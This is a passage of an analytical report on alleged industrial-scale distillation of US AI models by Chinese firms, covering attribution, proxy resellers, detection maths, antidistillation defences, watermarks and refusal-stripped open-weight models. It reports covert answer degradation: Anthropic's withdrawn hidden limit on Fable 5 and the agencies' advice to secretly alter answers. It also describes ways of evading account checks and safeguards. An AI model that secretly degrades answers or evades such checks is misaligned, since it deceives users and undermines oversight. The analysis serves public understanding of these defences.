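| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
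| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic produced all these counts itself, and no outsider has checked them. The two Alibaba counts cover overlapping periods, so they shouldn't be added together. Even if the second includes every exchange in the first, Anthropic attributed another 122 million exchanges to Alibaba after writing to the senators. Either the campaign grew a lot in June and July or Anthropic had missed much of it earlier.

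The agencies' advisory contains some mistakes. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, after the period ended and months after R1 came out in January. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download without a fraudulent account. These errors make the advisory's lists of who copied which model less reliable, but they don't refute its main accusation.

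Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, called the advisory's allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but The Next Web points out that knowing about a campaign is different from directing it.

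Alibaba did react to Anthropic in one way, by banning its staff from using Claude Code. Hale (2026) reported in July, in *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code*, that the company had security concerns because the tool had been tracking whether its users were in China. The ban suggests that some employees had been using a product that Anthropic doesn't sell to Chinese companies.

### Tracing accounts to companies

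Anthropic attributed the February campaigns "with high confidence" using IP addresses and other technical evidence. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic used request metadata to trace the DeepSeek campaign to specific researchers, and matched metadata from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans.

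This is reasonable evidence, since several independent clues pointing to one company are harder to explain away than a single IP address. But Anthropic has not published the metadata, so readers have to trust its judgement. Shared infrastructure can also cause errors. Some of the fraudulent accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so assigning a whole account to one company would lead to a miscount.

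### Tiers with weak checks

In February, Anthropic identified education, start-up and security research accounts as the kinds fraudsters most often exploited. Providers commonly offer such users free or discounted access, and a student or small new company has little history to check. Anthropic responded by tightening verification for all three.

The agencies say that Chinese companies also abused ordinary paid tiers by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers to save money. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a similar trade among attackers more generally, in which automated systems register many accounts, use up the free trials and get around usage limits on premium models.

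Ant Group and ByteDance reportedly reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*). The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) attributes the report to the Financial Times. Anthropic's rules exclude foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but a subsidiary in Singapore can have a genuine address, bank account and business registration, so the provider has to find out who owns it. If the subsidiary buys through a cloud platform, the cloud company may be the only one that knows who the owner is.

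Zero data retention also helped hide how accounts were used. In May, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported regions access to Claude. The platform sent their requests through US infrastructure and a zero-retention service, which hid the content. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days, and its users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero retention.

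The evidence on less-restricted versions is more encouraging. Anthropic observed no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only approved users could access. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another US company's leading model, specifically because they thought the safeguards on those were weaker. If a provider protects only its newest model, copyists can therefore still use its older ones, and they can also go to a competitor. Fable's safeguards may not have stopped every attempt, since the agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train its Kimi K3 model.

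### Transfer stations

Most of the campaigns relied on proxy resellers, which people in China call transfer stations. The reseller's server forwards each customer's request to Claude through one of the reseller's accounts and passes back the answer, so Anthropic learns nothing about the customer beyond what the request contains.

The trade in Claude access is large enough that some resellers have offices. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a building in Beijing's Haidian District where, according to one occupant, six of roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Neither figure gives the size of the whole market, because the first is one person's count of one building and the second includes only accounts that Anthropic caught. Resellers use false identities,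 stolen payment cards and stolen API keys to obtain accounts.

Resellers help people copy models partly because they have many other customers. An account that Anthropic investigated over an application for virus research turned out to be serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. If a few of those customers had been collecting training data, their requests would have been mixed with everyone else's.

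Many resellers also save the conversations without telling their customers, and sell them. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts from data vendors. Buyers of transcripts don't need a Claude account, so account checks can't stop them. Anthropic also says MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, so Anthropic suspects that MiniMax runs it to gather training data.

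Moonshot and DeepSeek are accused of silently forwarding some customers' requests to Claude, returning Claude's answers as their own models' work, and keeping exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. An engineer at a Chinese state-owned company sent internal code and working passwords to Anthropic while believing they were using Moonshot's Kimi. Xiaomi instead answered customers with its own model and later replayed their conversations through Claude.

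Relayed requests are especially hard to recognise as copying because real people wrote them for real purposes, so they are as varied as normal use.

### Twenty-six exchanges a day

A copyist can spread millions of exchanges across so many accounts that each looks ordinary. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account. Alibaba's campaign in the June letter involved 28.8 million exchanges over 25,000 accounts, or 1,152 per account. Over 45 days, that is about 26 a day, which a programmer can easily send to Claude in a morning.

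Anthropic's September report gives enough detail to do the same sum for other campaigns.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's relay | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Zhipu, one part of its campaign | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 282 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | About 850 |

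The averages differ by a factor of more than 100. Moonshot's accounts were less active than those of many genuine customers. At Alibaba's peak, each account averaged about 850 requests a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. No person could keep that up by hand, but a legitimate business may send far more through the API. The request rate alone would therefore look strange only on an account that claimed to belong to one person.

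The average of 26 a day per account could also come from a few very busy accounts and many idle ones, and Anthropic has not published the distribution. The average therefore shows that someone copying a model could stay inconspicuous, but not that every Alibaba account did.

### When a subscription is cheaper

Whether a flat subscription is cheaper than the API depends on how much the customer uses the model. Claude Fable 5.2's API costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so an exchange with 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 5.6 cents (1.6 for input and 4 for output). Suppose a premium subscription costs $200 a month, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's top individual plans did in 2025, and its limits allow all the traffic in the table.

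| Exchanges per account per day | API price for 30 days | Subscription |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $10 | $200 |
| 26 | $44 | $200 |
| 119 | $200 | $200 |
| 850 | $1,428 | $200 |

With exchanges of this size, the subscription is cheaper than the API only above 119 exchanges a day. At 850 a day, it costs about a seventh of the API price. A copyist who wants the discount therefore has to use each account heavily, which makes the account easier to spot. Spreading the work thinly across accounts means paying for unused capacity. Sharing a subscription among several developers is one way to use it fully.

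The break-even point depends on the length of the exchanges. Alibaba sought long programming tasks, and if each exchange had ten times as many tokens, the subscription would pay off at 12 exchanges a day. An account sending 26 a day would then save money without standing out, though the savings wouldn't matter to someone paying with a stolen card.

### Finding the group

One account's activity may reveal little, so providers look for groups of accounts that behave alike. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Requests from such groups can also be repetitive. One request for a careful data analysis is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is building a training set.

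A hypothetical example shows how much grouping helps. Suppose that 1% of ordinary users' requests and 5% of a copyist's match a known pattern, and that every account sends 26 requests a day. A provider that flags any account with at least two matches in a day will catch about 38% of the copyist's accounts and wrongly flag 2.8% of the ordinary ones. If there are 25,000 copying accounts and a million ordinary ones, it will flag about 9,400 copying accounts and 28,000 ordinary ones, so about three out of four flags will be wrong.

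Now suppose that shared payment details link 1,000 accounts, which together send 26,000 requests a day. The provider should expect about 260 matches if the accounts belong to ordinary users, and rarely more than 310 by chance, but about 1,300 if they belong to the copyist. The same weak signal now separates the two cases almost perfectly. The hard part is now linking the accounts, which is why resellers use so many different identities, cards and addresses.

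The agencies recommend tracking how much of its paid allowance each customer uses. Most subscribers leave much of their allowance unused, whereas a shared account may run near its limit constantly. Other warning signs are a new account that reaches its limit immediately and an individual account with as much traffic as a large company. Each of these signs also fits some honest customers, such as a programmer who leaves an agent running overnight.

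Anthropic has built classifiers to detect distillation and strengthened them when it launched Fable 5. It has not published how many copiers they miss or how many legitimate customers they wrongly block. The agencies' advisory gives no error rates for its recommended checks either. The disclosures show that detection sometimes works, but outsiders can't tell how often without those rates. Errors would be harder to notice if providers followed the agencies' advice to secretly alter answers for suspected copiers.

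Companies can detect more copying by sharing information. According to US agencies, copyists spread requests over several providers and switch routes automatically when one blocks them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* describes central systems that remove identifying metadata and choose the cheapest available route for each request. In its cybersecurity campaign, Zhipu collected answers from another US company's model and used Claude mainly to grade them. Anthropic could see the grading and the other company could see the answers, but they would need to share information to see the whole process.

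### Checking organisations

In April 2025, before the 2026 disclosures, OpenAI introduced organisation verification for API customers who want to use some of its most advanced models. Verification requires a government-issued ID from a country where OpenAI offers its service, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Anyone who wanted 25,000 verified organisations within the 45 days of Alibaba's campaign would therefore need 25,000 different IDs.

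An ID check makes creating accounts much harder than a payment card check does, because passports are much harder to get than disposable card numbers. But it applies to organisations using the API, so it doesn't stop people from sharing consumer subscriptions. Someone who steals a verified customer's key doesn't need an ID, and a reseller needs only one verified organisation to serve many hidden customers. An ID also doesn't show who ultimately owns the business.

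Anthropic checks identities more selectively. When its systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, they can require the user to verify their identity, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail. Most customers don't have to go through this check, but it can only catch accounts that have already raised suspicion.

Those copying the models have so far recovered quickly from bans. When Anthropic shut down a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic tightened its checks after its February disclosure, but the counts for May to July are far higher than those it disclosed then. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but there is no sign in the published numbers that tighter checks reduced the copying.

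Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the US government's April plan would much worry Chinese laboratories. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* agrees that technical defences alone will not deter them, because a company that gets caught loses some accounts but keeps the model answers it has already collected.

### How much the copying helped

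The US government has made two rather different assessments of distillation. The agencies' advisory calls it the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development and says that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios had conceded in April that the copies do not match the originals' full abilities. He also described distillation as a "fragile" foundation. Both assessments could be right, since a company might depend on distillation and still produce a weaker model, but the advisory's claim is much stronger and needs more evidence.

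The agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is a poor guide to how much a model gained, because not every exchange is used for training. Moonshot used some of its exchanges to serve customers. Zhipu used most of its three million over one ten-day period to clean up outputs it had already distilled. Alibaba also had Claude help build its internal tools for developing models, which is useful to Alibaba but closer to using Claude as a programmer than to copying it.

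A small number of answers can also be valuable for training. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. In another, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use, and that Beijing encourages it to make AI cheaper but does not tell companies to distil American models.

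The review supports the view that distillation is common and useful in China, but it doesn't show that distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress. The people Reuters interviewed disagreed about that. A US official said Washington believes it is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work.

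Benchmark scores cannot settle the dispute. SCSP is an American think tank that wants stronger action against adversarial distillation. Its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and warns that a narrowing gap between US and Chinese models does not show what narrowed it. It reports that the gap between the best models from each country on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then widened to about nine by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

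So most of the narrowing came before or soon after late 2024, the earliest date the agencies give for the campaigns. The gap then grew during 2025, when, according to the agencies, copying was widespread. This suggests the campaigns alone didn't close the gap, but they could have had a smaller effect. Chinese companies may have distilled American models earlier on a scale nobody noticed. They might also have fallen further behind in 2025 without the copied data.

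A direct test of whether the copying helped would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers and compare the results. Chinese companies have the data to do this but have not published a comparison. Anthropic says, without giving figures, that its own experiments produced significant gains in programming and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If that is right, the campaigns probably helped. But Anthropic has an interest in the answer, because it argues that distillation explains much of China's apparent progress and so strengthens the case for restricting chip exports. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai also points out this connection.

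Copying probably made several Chinese models better at programming and reasoning, and cheaper to develop. The claim that copying is the core of their makers' strategy is unproven.

### What the law covers

Distillation itself is not illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to train competing models, but the usual remedy for breaking a contract is a civil suit, and a US company would struggle to enforce a judgment in China. When American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. According to Reuters, they said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitment.

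Just Security considers two ways to prosecute the copyists. Prosecutors could treat the models' answers as trade secrets, but the law is unsettled on whether something a company sells to any customer can qualify. They could instead charge the copyists with unauthorised access to a computer, which fits better because the copyists used fraudulent credentials to get around the restrictions. That charge depends on how the copyists gained access, so it would not cover a company that only bought transcripts. Under either approach, the defendants would mostly be in China, beyond the reach of prosecutors.

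Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, reports that current export controls do not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation. In a June order, the government treated use of Fable by a foreigner as an export. The order restricted who could use the model but did not limit what they could do with its answers.

Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy because they trained their models on other people's work. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). Elon Musk, whose xAI competes with Anthropic, called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that the campaigns used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, that authors can sue American companies in American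 courts, and that the government's security interest doesn't depend on the companies' innocence. These points justify government action better than they answer the charge of hypocrisy.

Just Security proposes putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, and then imposing financial sanctions if the copying continues. The US government already put Zhipu, another of the accused companies, on the list in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but Anthropic says Zhipu was distilling Claude in June 2026.

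## Hiding reasoning, altering answers and marking text to deter copying

Bans and tighter account checks have not visibly reduced copying, so providers also try to make answers less useful to people copying their models. They can omit part of an answer, change its wording to hamper training, or mark the text so that the mark shows up in any model trained on it. These measures affect honest customers too, because the provider often can't tell who is copying.

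### Why reasoning traces are worth hiding

The final answer to a maths problem may be a single number, while the reasoning trace contains the steps that led to it, including checks and wrong turns. A student model trained on traces can learn a method that works on other problems, but it learns very little from the number alone. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the US think tank IAPS, lists these intermediate steps among the outputs that help a copier approximate the original model. According to SecureWorld, US agencies say DeepSeek prompted American models to narrate their reasoning step by step for this purpose.

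OpenAI hid the traces of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and showed users a summary instead, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons. But DeepSeek's R1 displayed its full trace in January 2025, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the same a month later. In May 2025 Google and Anthropic both switched to summaries. Anthropic offered full traces to customers who asked its sales team, so seeing the full reasoning now depended on access tier.

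Showing summaries instead of full reasoning makes mistakes harder to trace. A developer whose program gets a wrong answer can't read the reasoning to find the faulty step, and the summary may leave that step out. Safety researchers lose more, because they read traces for signs that a model plans to deceive its user, is exploiting a flaw in its grading, or suspects it is being tested. If only the provider can see the full trace, outsiders have to rely on its account of what the trace contains. A provider could limit this loss by giving vetted researchers full traces under contract.

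### What a student learns from summaries

Summaries may not protect the reasoning very well. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that earlier studies tested the student too soon, straight after distillation. A serious copier would then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and its developer adjusts its parameters to make the successful attempts more likely.

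Distillation and reinforcement learning complement each other. Reinforcement learning can reward only correct answers that a model already produces sometimes. Suppose a student has a 0.01% chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt. In 64 attempts, it has a 0.6% chance of succeeding at least once, so there is almost never anything to reward. If distillation raises the chance per attempt to 2%, at least one of the 64 attempts will succeed about 73% of the time, and reinforcement learning can build on that success. In the team's experiments on maths problems, reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for almost every model, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both.

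A copied trace can therefore be inaccurate and still get the student started. The team tested this with an open teacher model whose full traces it could see. One student trained on those traces, and another on approximate traces that the team rebuilt from summaries and final answers. The second student was worse straight after distillation, but after reinforcement learning there was essentially no gap on the two harder tests. Both did better than a student that had skipped distillation.

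The team got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers, using full traces it extracted through a weakness it reported to the companies. Google had already fixed that weakness, so the team had no full traces from Gemini to compare.

These main comparisons did not include a student trained on final answers alone, so they don't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the answers. A provider could protect its reasoning by removing the summaries if students learn mainly from them, but if students learn mainly from the answers, this would hurt users and achieve little. The students were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and they learned only maths. The companies accused of copying Claude train far larger models and mostly wanted help with programming and long tasks.

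Leaving out even more would stop some copying, but many customers pay for that same material. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematician and a copier who ask for the same proof. If the provider left out steps to hinder the copier, the mathematician would lose them too. The team expects customers to prefer a better model to a better-protected one, so a provider that held back much more than its rivals would lose business. Summaries also reportedly keep models from revealing passwords and API keys memorised in training.

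### Antidistillation sampling

A provider could publish reasoning traces that are bad to learn from, instead of hiding its traces. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this token by token. A model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. The proposed method raises the probability of tokens that would make a student model trained on them perform worse.

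The provider doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a model of its own, called the proxy, as a stand-in. It defines the harm done by a candidate token x as

Δ(x) = ℓ(proxy after one training step on x) − ℓ(proxy before that step)

Here ℓ, the loss, measures how badly the proxy performs on a chosen task, such as a set of maths problems. If Δ(x) is positive, training on x makes the proxy worse. The teacher then picks x with a probability proportional to

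exp( log p(x) / τ + λ Δ(x) )

In this formula, p(x) is the teacher's own probability for the token, the temperature τ controls how randomly the teacher chooses, and λ sets how much the harm counts. When λ is zero, the teacher samples as usual.

In this invented example, τ is 1 and the teacher can choose "so", "thus" or "banana", which have harm scores of 0, 0.8 and 2.

| Token | Usual probability | With λ = 1 | With λ = 4 |
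|---|---|---|---|
| so | 60% | 40.1% | 4.5% |
| thus | 39.9% | 59.4% | 73.2% |
| banana | 0.1% | 0.5% | 22.3% |

At the lower setting, the teacher mostly swaps one sensible word for another, which a reader wouldn't notice. At the higher setting, it writes "banana" more than a fifth of the time.

Calculating Δ directly would mean training the proxy separately on every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher writes a token. The team found a shortcut. It makes one copy of the proxy in advance and shifts the copy's parameters slightly in the direction that increases the loss. It then compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each token:

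Δ(x) ≈ [ log p(x) from the worsened copy − log p(x) from the proxy ] / ε

The number ε sets the size of the shift. If the worsened copy gives a token a higher probability than the proxy does, training on that token would push a student in the same harmful direction. The provider still has to run both versions for every token the teacher generates, which adds computation to each answer.

### What it costs and how long it lasts

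Savani and colleagues tested the method on maths problems with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student from a different model family than the proxy. The teacher could still solve 70% of the problems while writing traces that made the student perform worse than if it had never trained on them. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which the teacher's accuracy fell by about 20% and the student's by about 40%.

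The team's published examples show damage to the text that accuracy scores don't measure. At a setting where the teacher scored 82%, one trace read normally apart from oddities such as a stray "Stingy" before the name Betty. At 71%, an answer about a painter's earnings began by repeating the word "fiber" several times and apologizing for being unable to help with painting charges, then gave the correct total. At 28%, long stretches were fragments of English and Chinese. A customer checking only the final total might accept the second example, but nobody could use its trace to check the reasoning. Providers that already hide their traces would have to apply the method to summaries and final answers, where customers would mind the damage more.

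The harm to the student also fades. Javaheri and colleagues trained a small student on teacher traces designed to harm students, using three settings that cut the teacher's own accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three weakened the student at first. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings almost caught up with one trained on normal traces, and they did better than a student that had never seen the teacher's traces. The harm lasted only at the strongest setting, which made the teacher too inaccurate for customers to want. The team thinks that even a 10% loss of accuracy would probably be too much for a commercial model.

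Newer methods try to reduce the damage to the text. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewords the trace while keeping its content. Among other things, it targets self-talk, such as "wait, let me check", which carries little reasoning. The method weakened students of up to 32 billion parameters, much larger than those in the other experiments. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) also rewrites traces, and compares the result with DOGe, an earlier method that retrains only the teacher's last layer so that its answers stay correct while its token probabilities move away from a proxy student's.

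*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) trains a small add-on for the teacher in advance, so the provider doesn't have to run a proxy while the teacher generates text. A single setting controls the add-on's strength. In the paper's examples, the add-on produces cleaner traces than antidistillation sampling, whose traces sometimes mix languages.

Cleaner text would remove one obstacle to using these methods, but it wouldn't make the harm to the student model last. Javaheri and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had trained the student further with reinforcement learning before judging a defence. They also doubt that subtle changes can protect a trace that still contains all its information, because rewording tends to destroy those changes. This objection applies most directly to methods designed to preserve the content.

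### Anthropic's silent limit on AI research

Altering answers works best in secret, because a copier who knows that a provider has altered an answer can discard it. Anthropic tried this in June 2026 to avoid helping other developers build frontier AI models. Fable 5 users see a notice when a classifier sends their request about security or biology to Opus. But for requests such as how to design an AI chip or spread a training run over many computers, Fable would have answered less helpfully without telling the user.

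Willison (2026) quotes the passage in the original system card where Anthropic disclosed this. Anthropic planned to alter the user's request, steer the model's internal activity or apply a small amount of extra training. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

If those organisations had made all the affected requests and sent only an average amount of traffic, the limits would have applied to more than 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send far more traffic than the average customer, which would lower that share.

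Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers whose systems might pose similar risks without comparable safeguards. The companies it worried about most were also the most likely to ignore its terms against building competing models.

The protest began within hours of the release on 9 June. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that it came from both open-source researchers and AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secret withdrawal of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use talk of safety to justify monopolies. Anthropic apologised the next day and made the limits visible. It revised the system card on 11 June, and flagged requests now go to Opus with a notice.

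*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard by rewording blocked requests. To withstand this, the provider has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. A hidden limit is harder to test, so the provider can make it narrower. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms as it refined the visible classifiers.

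That argument is sound but incomplete, because the limit also affects users whose answers it never changes. Suppose 1% of answers about machine learning disappoint for ordinary reasons, and another 0.03% disappoint because of a hidden limit. The limit then causes only about 3% of the disappointing answers, but a user can't tell which ones and has reason to suspect them all. Someone measuring how well Fable writes training software would also unknowingly publish a score for the weakened model.

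The harm from a false alarm also differs between the two systems. Under the visible system, the user gets a labeled answer from Opus and can take the question elsewhere. Under the hidden system, a researcher might build on deliberately poor advice and find out only after an expensive training run has failed. Users can probably tolerate a larger number of visible errors more easily than a small number of hidden ones.

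Making the limits visible didn't satisfy everyone. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while denying that help to others. He argued that if the aim was to slow progress at the frontier, the leading company should be the one to abstain.

### Altering answers for suspected copiers

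Three months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised American AI companies to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected copiers to make copying less useful. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the advice was to do this when a provider is highly confident that a user is copying, and not to tell the user. According to SecureWorld, the possible changes include shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, and variations in style. The agencies justified the secrecy much as Anthropic had, saying that a copier who learned of the change would find a way around it.

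The agencies advise measures that depend on who seems to be asking, whereas Anthropic's limit depended on what the user asked. The agencies' approach is fairer in principle, because a student with an innocent question about training a model would get a full answer. But it works only if the provider identifies copiers correctly. When a provider judges accounts one at a time, most of those it flags can be ordinary customers. Even a group of linked accounts run by a proxy reseller carries requests from people who have nothing to do with copying.

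SecureWorld reports that the agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes. Evaluators, like copiers, often send thousands of similar prompts, so a provider might have to know in advance who the evaluators are. That would weaken any test of what ordinary customers get, because the provider could treat evaluators better than everyone else.

Providers could close a suspected copier's account instead of altering the answers. A wrongly accused customer would then know what had happened and could complain. The argument for altering answers is that copiers who lose their accounts have so far returned quickly with others, whereas a copier who doesn't notice the change keeps paying for poor data and may train a model on it.

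Copiers may well notice these countermeasures, though, since the agencies themselves say that Chinese companies run quality checks to detect them. The mildest changes would do little harm to a customer whom the provider had wrongly suspected, but the experiments with antidistillation sampling suggest that a copier could train away the effects. Making the reasoning shallower would hinder the copier more, but it would also do more harm to the innocent customer. SecureWorld adds that any legitimate heavy user may wonder whether a provider is degrading its answers, now that the agencies have published the advice.

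### Watermarks that pass to a student

A watermark is a pattern in a model's choice of words that readers can't see but that anyone with the secret key can detect. It doesn't affect the quality of the answers and is meant to expose copying afterwards. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark that Meta developed.

At each step, the secret key and the few tokens just written determine a number R between 0 and 1 for every candidate token. The numbers look random to anyone without the key. If the model gives a token probability p, the token's score is

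R^(1/p)

and the model writes the token with the highest score. Suppose it gives "big" a probability of 60% and "large" 40%, and the key produces R = 0.5 for "big" and 0.8 for "large". The scores are about 0.32 and 0.57, so the model writes "large". With other preceding words the numbers would be different, and on average "large" wins exactly 40% of the time. The watermark therefore makes no word more common overall.

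To check a text, the detector computes R for each token and adds up −ln(1 − R). Text without the watermark averages 1 per token. If the model had two equally likely options at every step, watermarked text averages 1.5, because the model always took the option with the higher R.

| Length of text | Expected total without watermark | Typical chance variation | Expected total with watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
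| 25 tokens | 25 | 5 | 37.5 |
| 400 tokens | 400 | 20 | 600 |

A sentence of 25 tokens gives only moderate evidence of a watermark, while 400 tokens are nearly conclusive. The watermark is undetectable where only one token makes sense, because the model has no alternatives to select from.

The pattern can pass to a student because the key gives the same numbers whenever the same few tokens come before. If the key favours "large" after "it was a", the teacher will tend to write "large" there, and a student trained on many such answers learns this as ordinary usage. The teacher's owner can then collect text from the student and run the detector on it. Researchers call a watermark with this property "radioactive" because it contaminates models trained on the marked text.

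A model using a single watermarking key would also give the same answer every time someone repeated a prompt. TextSeal avoids this by switching randomly between two keys, and its detector checks for both. Sander and colleagues report that the signal survived when a student model was trained on watermarked reasoning traces. In 6,000 comparisons across five languages, people noticed no difference in quality between marked and unmarked text.

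The accusations against Chinese companies rest largely on account data that Anthropic has not published. A radioactive watermark could help with this weakness, because an outside laboratory that held the key could test a suspect model itself, using text from the model without needing its weights.

However, finding the mark would show only that the student had trained on the teacher's text, not how its developer had obtained it. People publish AI-written text widely online, so a company that never opened a fraudulent account could pick up traces of the mark. The mark is also weakest in code and exact calculations, where the model has few free choices, and programming was one of the main abilities copiers sought from Claude. Javaheri and colleagues point out that rephrasing often destroys watermarks. A student trained on reworded text might show no sign of the text's source.

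### Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company is adding the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice on marking such content in July, along with around 190 others. The watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Like TextSeal, it changes only the source of the randomness used to choose between suitable words.

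Anthropic describes this watermark as a way to tell whether Claude helped to write a text and does not mention distillation, so it would be wrong to assume that the mark detects copying. A related method might leave a trace in a student model, but TextSeal's results can't establish that for a different watermark with different settings. Much of the copying that Anthropic has disclosed took place before August, and the company was still working to add the mark to its older models.

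Anthropic has so far restricted access to its detector. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, those with access include selected businesses that must check their own Claude outputs under the Act. Wider access would help people identify AI-written text, but it would also let a copier confirm that it had removed the mark from its training data. And because the mark carries no information about users, Anthropic could find it in a rival's model and still not know which accounts had supplied the text.

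## Open-weight models with their refusals removed

Account bans, hidden reasoning and watermarks only work when the provider runs the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Further training can remove those refusals, and people who do this often post the altered model for others to download. That model falls outside every access tier, because nobody checks who runs it or logs what it writes.

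### How common they are

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) at the AI security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for altered models that users had published between January 2024 and early March 2026. They found 3,471 altered models whose makers had deliberately weakened the refusals, as well as 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers.

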